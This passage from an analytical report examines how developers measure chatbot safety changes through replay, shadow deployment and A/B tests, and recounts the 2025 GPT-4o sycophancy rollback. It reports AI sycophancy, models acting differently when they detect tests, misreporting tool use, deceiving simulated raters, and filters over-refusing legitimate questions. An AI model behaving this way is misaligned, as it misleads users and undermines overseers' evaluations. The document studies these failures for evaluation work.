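| **False alarms** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **All flags** | 1,090 | 1,045 |

The number of flags falls by only 4%, so the developer might abandon a mitigation that works. It could just as easily adopt one that doesn't reduce harm. If the new version only changes the chatbot's wording, and this lowers the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.08%, flags fall by 18% although just as many people come to harm. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant answers in real conversations about psychosis and mania fell by 65%, but errors of this kind could make that estimate too high or too low.

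Having people check a random sample corrects most of this. Before the change, reviewers read a random half of the 1,090 flagged messages and find 45 real cases, which suggests a total of about 90, give or take 18. After the change, they read a random half of the 1,045 flagged messages and find 22 or 23, which suggests a total of about 45, give or take 13. The improvement is now visible, as long as the reviewers apply the same standard both times.

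Missed cases are much harder to count. Only ten of the 998,910 unflagged messages are real cases, so reviewers who read 10,000 of them at random will probably find none. By the rule of three, that result would still be compatible with about 300 missed cases. Reviewers can get a better estimate by reading more of the messages that scored just below the detector's threshold, as long as they correct for oversampling them. They should also repeat the exercise after every change, because a new version may fail in ways the detector was never built to recognise.

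The same caution applies to Sharma and colleagues' best-known figure, that 0.076% of conversations (760 in a million) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. A false alarm rate of 0.05% would account for about two thirds of these. The human check can't rule that out, because a moderate case that the model classified as severe still counted as agreement within one level. The researchers say their rates are not high-precision estimates.

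## What can a trial on live traffic show about a safety change?

Logs show how people used the current version of a product, but the developer has to run a new version to find out how it would behave. The developer can do this in steps that expose more and more users: replay old conversations with the new version, run a new filter silently on current ones, give the new version to a small random group in an A/B test, and then extend it gradually to everyone. Later steps reveal problems that earlier ones can't, but they also put more people at risk if the change is bad.

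### Replaying old conversations

In a replay, software cuts off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. The user never receives this reply, so a developer can safely test even a model that may behave badly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces the method, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluate it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools.

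After each release, the researchers compared the predictions with the rates in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction was 15 or about 7. In the 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that have caused trouble before, was correct 7 times.

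However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools. Better engineering could reduce these differences.

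Replay has an advantage over most tests because models rarely identify it as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones (5.4%), but almost 100% of traditional test material. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is therefore more likely to reveal its bad behavior in a replay.

Replay shows little about how users would react to a new model. If the new model handles distress better from the third message on, the conversation might be quite different by the twentieth, but a replay of the twentieth message still starts from the old model's earlier replies. Replay also ends after one reply, so it can't show whether the user calms down or leaves. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and temporary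 chats, which ChatGPT users may well choose for the subjects that worry a safety team most.

### Counting false refusals

A filter is easier to test than a model, because software can run it on existing conversations and count what it would block. The counting still takes care. The prototype of Anthropic's classifiers refused about 44% of traffic. For a later version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues measured an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, which amounts to only 19 conversations.

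With only 19 cases, the 95% interval for the count runs from about 11 to 30, so the true increase could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that would mean between 23,000 and 59,000 extra refusals each day.

The estimate would have been much less precise if the researchers had used different conversations for the filtered and unfiltered systems. Suppose the model refuses 3% of requests even without the filter, or about 150 in 5,000. Two random samples of that size could differ by 30 refusals through chance, which would hide an effect of 19. When both systems get the same conversations, the requests that the model refuses anyway cancel out, leaving only those affected by the filter. This works best if the model writes each answer once and the filter then checks it. If the model writes a new answer for each system, its own refusals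 vary at random, which adds back some of the noise.

The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. If 2% of the 5,000 conversations were about chemistry and all 19 extra refusals fell among them, the filter would refuse 19% of chemistry conversations. The subjects the rules cover matter too. This version covered only chemical weapons, while a filter built by the same method to cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic.

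Cunningham and colleagues ran the 2026 system silently on live traffic, a method called shadow deployment. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure measures something different from the earlier 0.38%, though the researchers compare the two. They list 0.073% for the older design in their comparison table, so the new rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs flagged even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

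The unit also changed from conversations to queries. If each query has a 0.05% chance of a flag and flags are independent, a conversation with ten queries has about a 0.5% chance of at least one. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, so the real rate per conversation would be lower. Even so, a developer could make a filter look up to ten times better by reporting flags per query instead of per conversation.

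A flag rate also differs from a false-refusal rate, because it includes correct flags. If the next version flags 40 queries in 100,000 instead of 50, it may be wrongly flagging ten fewer students or missing ten more attackers. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged queries to find out which.

A shadow deployment is also good at exposing faults that occur daily in real use but that nobody thought to include in a test set. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a production AI agent, with a rule that treated repeated stock text as a sign of fabricated content. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule misfired on star ratings that appeared in about ten legitimate sources. The developers corrected it the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This result is encouraging but limited. By the rule of three, it is still compatible with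 a false alarm on about one day in nine, and it does not show that the monitor would catch a real fabrication.

Because a shadow filter blocks nobody, it can't show what people do when they are blocked. A student might reword the question and get an answer, or give up on the product. An attacker might learn from each refusal.

### Setting up an A/B test

Some developers ask people which answers they prefer instead of observing how they behave. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that let ChatGPT consider signs of danger in a user's earlier conversations. In tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI also checked for side effects in everyday chats and found "no meaningful user preference" between answers with and without summaries.

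OpenAI says that result comes from internal testing but doesn't state the sample size. The result is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect a preference. If 400 people compare answers and split evenly, the true share who prefer the old ones could still be anywhere from 45% to 55%. Everyday chats are also an easy test, because ChatGPT is supposed to use a summary only when there is a serious safety concern. The people most likely to be harmed are those whose summary is wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes. A novelist whose research questions led to a summary about violent intent might get guarded answers for weeks without knowing why.

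An A/B test could measure such effects in real use. Before it starts, the developer has to decide whom to assign, what to measure, what must not get worse, and when to stop.

A trial of safety summaries should randomize users, not conversations. If the same person saw summaries in some conversations and not in others, an effect on trust could carry over into the conversations without them, and the comparison would miss it. The analysis must also treat people as the unit, because one person's conversations resemble each other. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) reports that allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large in one set of 29,936 conversations from 10,130 people. Since precision grows with the square root of the sample size, those conversations gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

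The main metric should be close to the harm the change is meant to reduce. Measures of activity are hard to interpret, even though software records them automatically. Kireyev studied how refusals affect whether people send another message, by comparing cases where a model given nearly the same prompt twice refused once and answered once. Refusals reduced continued use by 3 to 17 percentage points in 7 of 13 combinations of model and data set, and had no clear effect in the other 6.

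In one of those six, with GPT-3.5-turbo, continued use appeared to rise by 8.2 points, though the uncertainty was large. After a refusal, 78% of the messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request. A developer who launched a stricter filter and saw more messages might therefore be counting attempts to get round it rather than signs of satisfaction.

Kireyev's results also show why random assignment or something like it is necessary. With another model, Koala-13b, people who received a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than those who didn't. After adjusting for what they had asked, the gap was 3 points, and possibly zero. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. The data come from research websites that attract enthusiasts, so the effect sizes may not apply to a consumer product.

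Guardrail metrics are the measures that must not get worse. For a change meant to help suicidal users, one might be how often users who are not suicidal receive a crisis message. As in an uplift study, the developer should set the largest increase it would accept, say 10%, and launch only if the data rule out a larger one. False alarms become likely when there are many guardrails. With 20 independent ones, each tested at the 5% level, a change that affects none of them has a 64% chance of appearing to worsen at least one.

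The stopping rule determines when the test ends. If the developer looks at the results ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as a difference passes the usual 5% test, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%. The developer can avoid this by waiting for a fixed date or by using a stricter threshold for early looks. But it shouldn't wait for statistical significance if users are being seriously hurt, so the rule needs a separate provision for stopping early because of harm.

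### How many users does it take?

Suppose 0.07% of a chatbot's users, or 7 in 10,000, experience a certain harm during the test. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of users needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

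Here p₁ is the rate of harm with the old version and p₂ the rate with the new one. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements are extremely expensive to detect:

| Improvement to detect | Rates compared | Users per group | Expected cases, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm falls by half** | 0.07% and 0.035% | 67,000 | 47 and 24 |
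| **Harm falls by 10%** | 0.07% and 0.063% | 2.1 million | 1,490 and 1,341 |
| **Harm falls by half, but the detector also flags 0.1% of users by mistake** | 0.17% and 0.135% | 195,000 | 332 and 263 |

A company with half a million users could detect the halving, but it could not detect the 10% cut even if it enrolled everyone. False alarms are equally common in both groups, but they add noise, which almost triples the number of users required. If a test of a few thousand users finds "no difference" in such a harm, that is almost no evidence about whether the change works.

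### Looking only at relevant conversations

Most users never have a conversation that the change could affect. Leaving them out can make a test much more sensitive. Say 1% of users talk to the chatbot about distress, and a new way of replying raises the share of them who return the next day from 40% to 44%. Among all users, the rise is only 0.04 points, and the developer would need about 24 million people per group to detect it. If the developer compares only the people who mentioned distress, it needs about 2,400 of them per group, so it must enroll about 240,000 users in each group.

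Restricting the analysis to these conversations reduces the required sample much less when the harm occurs only in them. If 7% of the people who mention distress come to harm, that is the same 0.07% of all users as before. Detecting a halving of that rate takes about 630 relevant users per group, but to find them the developer must enroll about 63,000 people per group, hardly fewer than the 67,000 needed when all users are analyzed. The reduction is small because the other users contributed no cases and therefore little noise. Restricting the analysis still leaves far fewer conversations to read and removes the detector's false alarms in unrelated ones.

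The change may influence which conversations count as relevant, and this can distort the comparison. Imagine that 1,000 people in the old group mention distress and 70 of them get a harmful reply, a rate of 7%. The new version asks more people how they feel, so 2,000 mention distress, and again 70 get a harmful reply. The rate has halved, but just as many people have received harmful replies. To avoid this, the developer should select users by something that happened before the two versions could differ, such as the first message of the conversation. It should also check that both groups contain about the same number of relevant users.

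### Short trials, overlapping tests and attackers

Some effects take longer to appear or settle than the test lasts. People may explore a new version because it is new and lose interest after a week, which engineers call a novelty effect. They may also learn to avoid whatever a filter blocks. Refusals then fall even though the filter is just as strict, because users such as chemistry teachers have taken their questions elsewhere. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, so a week-long test will miss it however many people take part.

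Large companies run many experiments at once, and two changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. One team might teach a chatbot to ask distressed users directly about suicide, while another adds a filter that ends conversations about suicide methods. Someone who gets both changes could answer the chatbot's question honestly and be cut off. If each change reaches a random 10% of users, only 1% get both. The separate tests would barely show the problem, so the developer has to look at that 1% on its own.

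Attackers break the assumptions of an A/B test more directly, because they can hold accounts in both groups. Suppose attackers would get 100 harmful answers from each group under the old filter. A new filter blocks 50 of the 100 in its group, and the attackers get those 50 from their accounts in the other group instead. The test then shows 50 harmful answers with the new filter and 150 with the old one, an apparent reduction of two thirds, although the total is still 200. Attackers can also learn what the new filter blocks by comparing their accounts. Those blocked in a small trial have little reason to invent new methods while most accounts still have the old filter, so the new filter may do worse once every account has it.

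### Extending the change to everyone

After a successful test, the developer might raise the share of users with the new version from 1% to 10%, then to half, then to all. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure Copilot, Burns (2025) points out that such releases are rarely clearly "working" or "broken". A new model may improve some answers and worsen others, so the team has to measure many answers to decide whether to return to the old version.

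A gradual rollout can catch harms that were too rare for the A/B test, but only once enough people have the new version. If a service has 10 million users and the first 1% have no serious incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 incidents per 100,000 people. At that rate, there would be about 300 incidents after full release.

The developer also needs to keep some randomly chosen users on the old version during the rollout. Otherwise, it can only compare this month with last month, and a rise in blocked biology questions might be due to exam season. A lasting control group, often called a holdout, is the best way to detect slow effects such as dependence, but it raises an ethical question because the developer is withholding a change it believes is safer.

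### A mental-health chatbot tuned for return visits

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a system that repeatedly improves the instructions for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each round, AI agents study recent conversations and propose new instructions, and clinicians review every proposal before any user sees it. The company then compares one to three candidates with the current version for about 48 hours, assigning people at random by user ID. The winner is the candidate that most increases the share of people who return the next day. A candidate that does worse on automated checks for safety violations or sycophancy can't win. The company monitors the tests as they run, and software restores the old version if crisis handling gets worse.

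Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner. Multiplying their measured gains together gives a 29.4% increase in next-day return, which is too high. The candidate with the best result has usually had some luck as well, a bias known as the winner's curse. Zhu and colleagues corrected for it by moving each result towards the average gain of all the candidates:

corrected gain = average gain + b × (measured gain − average gain)

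The factor b is the variance of the candidates' true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. In the eighth round, the measured gain was 6.53% and the average for all candidates was 1.02%. The standard deviation was 1.88 for true effects and 3.07 for noise, so b was 1.88² ÷ (1.88² + 3.07²), or 0.27, and the corrected gain was about 2.5%. Correcting every round gave a total increase of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. The same bias affects safety changes, so a company that tests five filters and launches the one with the fewest false refusals should expect more false refusals in use than it measured.

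In the fourth round, the safety checks stopped one bad candidate, which instructed the chatbot to be brief. Its effect on next-day return was acceptable, but 13.78% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the current version. Measuring only return visits would have given no reason to reject it.

Other problems could have gone undetected. Safety violations made up only 0.018% of the current version's messages in that round. To detect a doubling, the company would have needed about 131,000 messages per group, even if each message were independent. The violations that Zhu and colleagues list are mostly things the chatbot might say, such as unsafe safety planning or unrequested diagnoses. A check of individual messages is less suited to detecting what the chatbot fails to ask. Under one rule that emerged from the process, Ash must never take a conversation to a greater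 emotional depth than the user has. Users may welcome this, but someone at risk of suicide may need to be asked about it directly before they will raise the subject. Ash has separate crisis protocols, and the published results don't suggest that the rule weakened them.

Next-day return is an awkward goal for mental health because people may stop coming back once they feel better, while those who are dependent will keep returning. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it is a stand-in for clinical outcomes, which take too long to measure in each round. They cite research in which people who used Ash more showed greater improvement in depression scores, but people who are improving may be more willing to keep using it.

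Ash has no holdout group because company policy forbids keeping people on instructions that the company strongly believes are worse. Each candidate is compared only with the latest winner, so a harm that grew slightly in every round could build up unnoticed. Sycophancy did not build up this way, and stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% throughout. For anything the company didn't measure, such as loneliness or contact with friends, there is no group still on the original instructions to compare with.

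### Social chatbots tuned for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* covers a much larger product, the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested eight new versions between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, usually giving each about 10% of traffic for a week. The two main metrics were engagement breadth, which is based on how regularly people use the chatbots during the week, and engagement depth, which is the average amount of use among people who use them at all. Seven of the eight versions improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

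Engagement depth has the selection problem described above. If 100 people send 100 messages each and another 100 send 10 each, the average is 55. A new version that drives away half of the light users raises the average to 70, although nobody is chatting more. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures have to be read together. Both rose for most versions. Neither measure shows whether someone enjoys a chat each evening or has stopped seeing friends.

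Meta handled safety mostly outside the A/B tests. A version had to pass automated evaluation and red-teaming before release, and filters rejected unsafe prompts and replies during use. The researchers also tracked false refusals, which fell from over 20% to under 5% on test prompts drawn from user traffic, and traits such as preachy tone, cheerfulness and willingness to cooperate. A chatbot could improve on nearly all of these metrics by being more agreeable, and the published trends don't include how often it gave a harmful answer or endorsed a false belief. The charts would therefore look much the same whether the model refused less because it judged requests better or because it had learned to go along with almost anything.

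## Why did a flattering version of ChatGPT pass its tests in 2025?

A company that picks chatbot versions by how much people like them may end up picking one that flatters its users. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update did well in automated tests and a live trial. OpenAI released it despite doubts from some of its own expert testers, and had to withdraw it within days.

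### From release to withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

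The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

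### What the four checks showed

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that an update goes through before release:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline evaluations** | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed test sets | Generally good |
| **Hands-on expert testing** | Whether the model feels helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
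| **Safety evaluations** | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No separate result published |
| **Small A/B test** | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already prohibited it. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

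The safety evaluations were poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it can occur without an attacker. A user who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan breaks no rule, and neither does a model that praises the plan. OpenAI did test for some other behavioural faults, such as deception, but mainly to track progress over time, so a bad score would not necessarily have stopped a launch.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI calls their work "vibe checks". Staff who know the Model Spec well spend a long time talking to each new model and judge how it behaves, partly to catch problems that the automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. The new model's tone and style bothered some of them. OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update that had good results on its other tests. OpenAI launched the update because the users in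 the trial had responded well.

### How the same bias entered twice

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. For the April update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

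Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new rewards, one of them based on thumbs, each give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average:

| Weights | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Main reward only** | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| **Main reward 80%, one new reward 20%** | 0.74 | 0.66 |
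| **Main reward 60%, both new rewards 20% each** | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Engineers who tested either new reward alone would see the frank answer score higher, but using both together makes training favour flattery. OpenAI says it often tests small adjustments separately, combines them and then evaluates the combined model. Evaluating the combined model could have revealed the problem, but only with a test that measured sycophancy.

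*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) adds that a model trained on several rewards improves fastest on whichever is easiest to earn. Agreeing with people is usually easier than giving them better advice. OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the company hasn't published how it weighted the rewards or an experiment that removed one change at a time. The explanation does fit the experiments in which training on simulated users' ratings led a small model to deceive them, and the one in which Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users responded to goodbyes with hearts.

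The A/B test then measured much the same thing the new reward had encouraged. Suppose users give a thumbs up to 70% of frank answers and 80% of flattering ones. If the old version flatters in 10% of its answers, its approval rate is 71%. If the new one flatters in 60%, its approval rate is 76%, even though its answers are no more useful. This looks to the product team like independent confirmation that the training worked. A larger trial would only measure the same misleading gain more precisely.

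OpenAI could have avoided this by having the trial measure something other than the user's own approval. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. A stranger reading the reply about the cereal café has no reason to feel flattered. In its first statement, OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which misses later regrets.

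### Where OpenAI and The New York Times differ

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. Their account broadly matches OpenAI's. Engineers made many versions of the update, and the company A/B tested a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said it felt off, but the company released it anyway.

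The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test reports. But if the employees are right, OpenAI's leaders had access to a much more specific warning than a vague feeling, and their decision to launch is harder to defend.

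OpenAI and four employees also emphasised different points in HH's favour. OpenAI's account says that users liked the model. The employees said that users preferred its responses and were also more likely to return to it daily. These accounts don't contradict each other, since OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics, but its post-mortem never mentions daily returns as a reason for the launch. A spokesperson told the reporters that the company pays attention to returning users because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but people may also return because they enjoy praise.

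Accounts disagree most about the repair. OpenAI said it had gone back to a version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was GG, a version from late March that had also been too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) supports part of this, saying that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use.

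The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH can't explain most of these cases, because it was in use for less than a week and the cases stretch over the spring and summer. As early as March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Altman asked staff to look into the emails, but a month later the company still had no sycophancy test for new versions.

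Some people in the AI field suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. Lambert considers the flattery an error of training and evaluation, and says that the people who shape chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies weren't thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a product team that had come to treat daily and weekly return visits as an important measure. Both accounts can be right, because a company that chooses among versions partly by return visits can end up with the most flattering one even if nobody who trained it wanted that.

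### Should the testers have been able to stop it?

There was a reasonable argument for launching. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of signals to check, and nearly all the measured ones looked good. The evidence against launching was the impressions of a few people, some of whom were mainly concerned about a change of style. New models often seem odd at first, and testers can talk themselves into liking or disliking one. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If a vague objection could block any of them, the company might have held back real improvements because a few employees preferred the old tone.

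But good results count against an objection only if the tests could have detected the fault. Here they couldn't, and the A/B test was worse than uninformative, as another invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault of the flattering kind:

| | Faulty updates | Sound updates |
|---|---|---|
| **All updates** | 100 | 900 |
| **Testers object** | 80 | 180 |
| **Testers object and the A/B test looks good** | 72 | 108 |

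The testers in this example object to a fifth of the sound updates, so an objection alone means only a 31% chance of a fault (80 of 260). The A/B test looks good for 90% of the faulty updates, because flattery pleases people, and for 60% of the sound ones. A good A/B result after an objection therefore raises the chance of a fault to 40% (72 of 180). If the fault were one that annoys users, such as rambling answers, the same result would have lowered that chance.

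A 40% chance of a fault justifies delaying an update, though not abandoning it. OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples, put 200 personal questions to both the old and the new version, and had other people compare the answers without knowing which version had produced each one. That would have taken days, and the update wasn't urgent. OpenAI had already named sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid and had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", so the launch was a mistake even given what the company knew then. The software developer Simon Willison also thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the vibe checks.

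When testers object to a model that did well on its tests, the company could first ask whether any of those tests would have detected the problem. If testers think the model has become worse at arithmetic, but it does better on 5,000 arithmetic problems, the company can reasonably launch. If they find it too flattering and nobody has measured that, the company should delay the launch for a fixed period while someone builds a quick test. It should also record every objection and what happened afterwards. After 20 or 30 launches, it would have some idea of how often its testers are right, which OpenAI's published account doesn't include.

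### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its post-mortem, OpenAI went further than such a rule and promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, improve its A/B tests, explain known limitations with each incremental update and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early in an "alpha" phase.

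OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use. The main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy in a random sample of answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

The A/B result is the more convincing of the two. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned what the grader disliked. That could affect the live figures too if the same grader produced them, which OpenAI doesn't say. But this time the company counted sycophantic answers in live traffic instead of relying on whether people liked them, so it no longer counted approval twice. The figures don't show how common sycophancy was to begin with.

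Many users preferred the more flattering model, as the Keep4o protests showed. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH therefore remained after the company improved its tests.

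Newer models still give way when users keep pushing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI model play a user who believes something false and argues for it over as many as 25 messages. They counted a model as having collapsed when it stated the false claim as a general truth, or if it had never given the correct answer in the first place, which was rare for the commercial models. On 100 false claims, these were the results:

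| Model | Collapsed within 5 messages | Collapsed within 25 messages |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 25% | 65% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 42% | 74% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 50% | 92% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 51% | 97% |

A lack of knowledge explains little of this. When a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, DeepSeek's written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but its reply agreed and left out the correction. Few real users would argue for 25 messages, and Tang and colleagues tested the models with minimal instructions, not inside products such as ChatGPT. They also didn't test GPT-4o, so their results can't show whether OpenAI's models have improved since 2025. The results do show that a five-message test would miss about half of the collapses that occur within 25 messages, and more than half for GPT-5.6 Terra.

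The evidence on OpenAI's other promises is mixed. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it replayed past conversations with the new model, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. But the forecasts cover only disallowed content, and flattery usually isn't disallowed.

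An update in August 2026 resembles the failed one more closely, because it too was an incremental change to ChatGPT's everyday manner. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), says that the model now offers a correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful. But the announcement has no section on known limitations, and the accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), gives no sycophancy score. Neither document mentions an alpha phase.

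The card discloses a new conflict between methods. The updated model did significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor in long conversations with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in online experiments. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

This decision is easier to defend than the one in 2025. The online experiments measured bad responses rather than user satisfaction, and the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so a model could do worse on them without doing much worse in ordinary use. But harmful replies about self-harm are rare, and a trial may need tens of thousands of users in each group to detect even a large change. OpenAI doesn't say how many users took part, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiments contradicted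 the warning or were too small to confirm it. They also can't tell whether an expert's unease has stopped a launch since 2025, because companies seldom announce the versions they don't release.

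## When is it acceptable to try safety changes on users?

Suppose a developer changes how its chatbot replies to people who mention suicide, so that it asks more direct questions and gives the number of a crisis line sooner. If this helps, everyone in the control group of an A/B test goes without a protection that works. But the questions might make some people close the window and tell nobody. Launching the change to all users would then spread the harm, and without a control group the developer might never find out.

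### Objecting to the comparison

Developers who launch a change without a trial also take a risk with their users. *Terracotta*, which describes software for classroom experiments, similarly argues that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class exposes students to the same risk of worse teaching as a controlled experiment would, and learns less from it.

People often object to an experiment that compares two policies even when they find both policies acceptable. Meyer, Heck and colleagues report this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), which covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from healthcare to self-driving cars. Meyer calls it the "A/B illusion", according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow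 certain safety steps. Some participants read that the director would print the steps on doctors' badges, others that a poster would list them, and a third group that the director would randomly assign patients to one method or the other and then adopt whichever worked better. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* cites surveys in which many people preferred giving everyone the worse of two policies to choosing between them at random.

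Researchers dispute how general this aversion is. Mazar and colleagues repeated the original study and ran six variations, for example asking people to rate several hospitals, and concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that the direct repetition reproduced the original result perfectly. The aversion therefore seems real in the original scenario, but it may depend on how researchers describe the choice.

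Meyer and colleagues' argument applies only to comparisons between two policies that people would accept separately. If a company couldn't defend giving one version to everyone, people are not mistaken to object when it gives that version to a random tenth of users.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook's software hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Some people saw fewer positive posts from their friends and others saw fewer negative ones, while comparison groups had posts hidden at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts, and used negative words slightly more often. Those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive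 words and fewer negative ones. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations.

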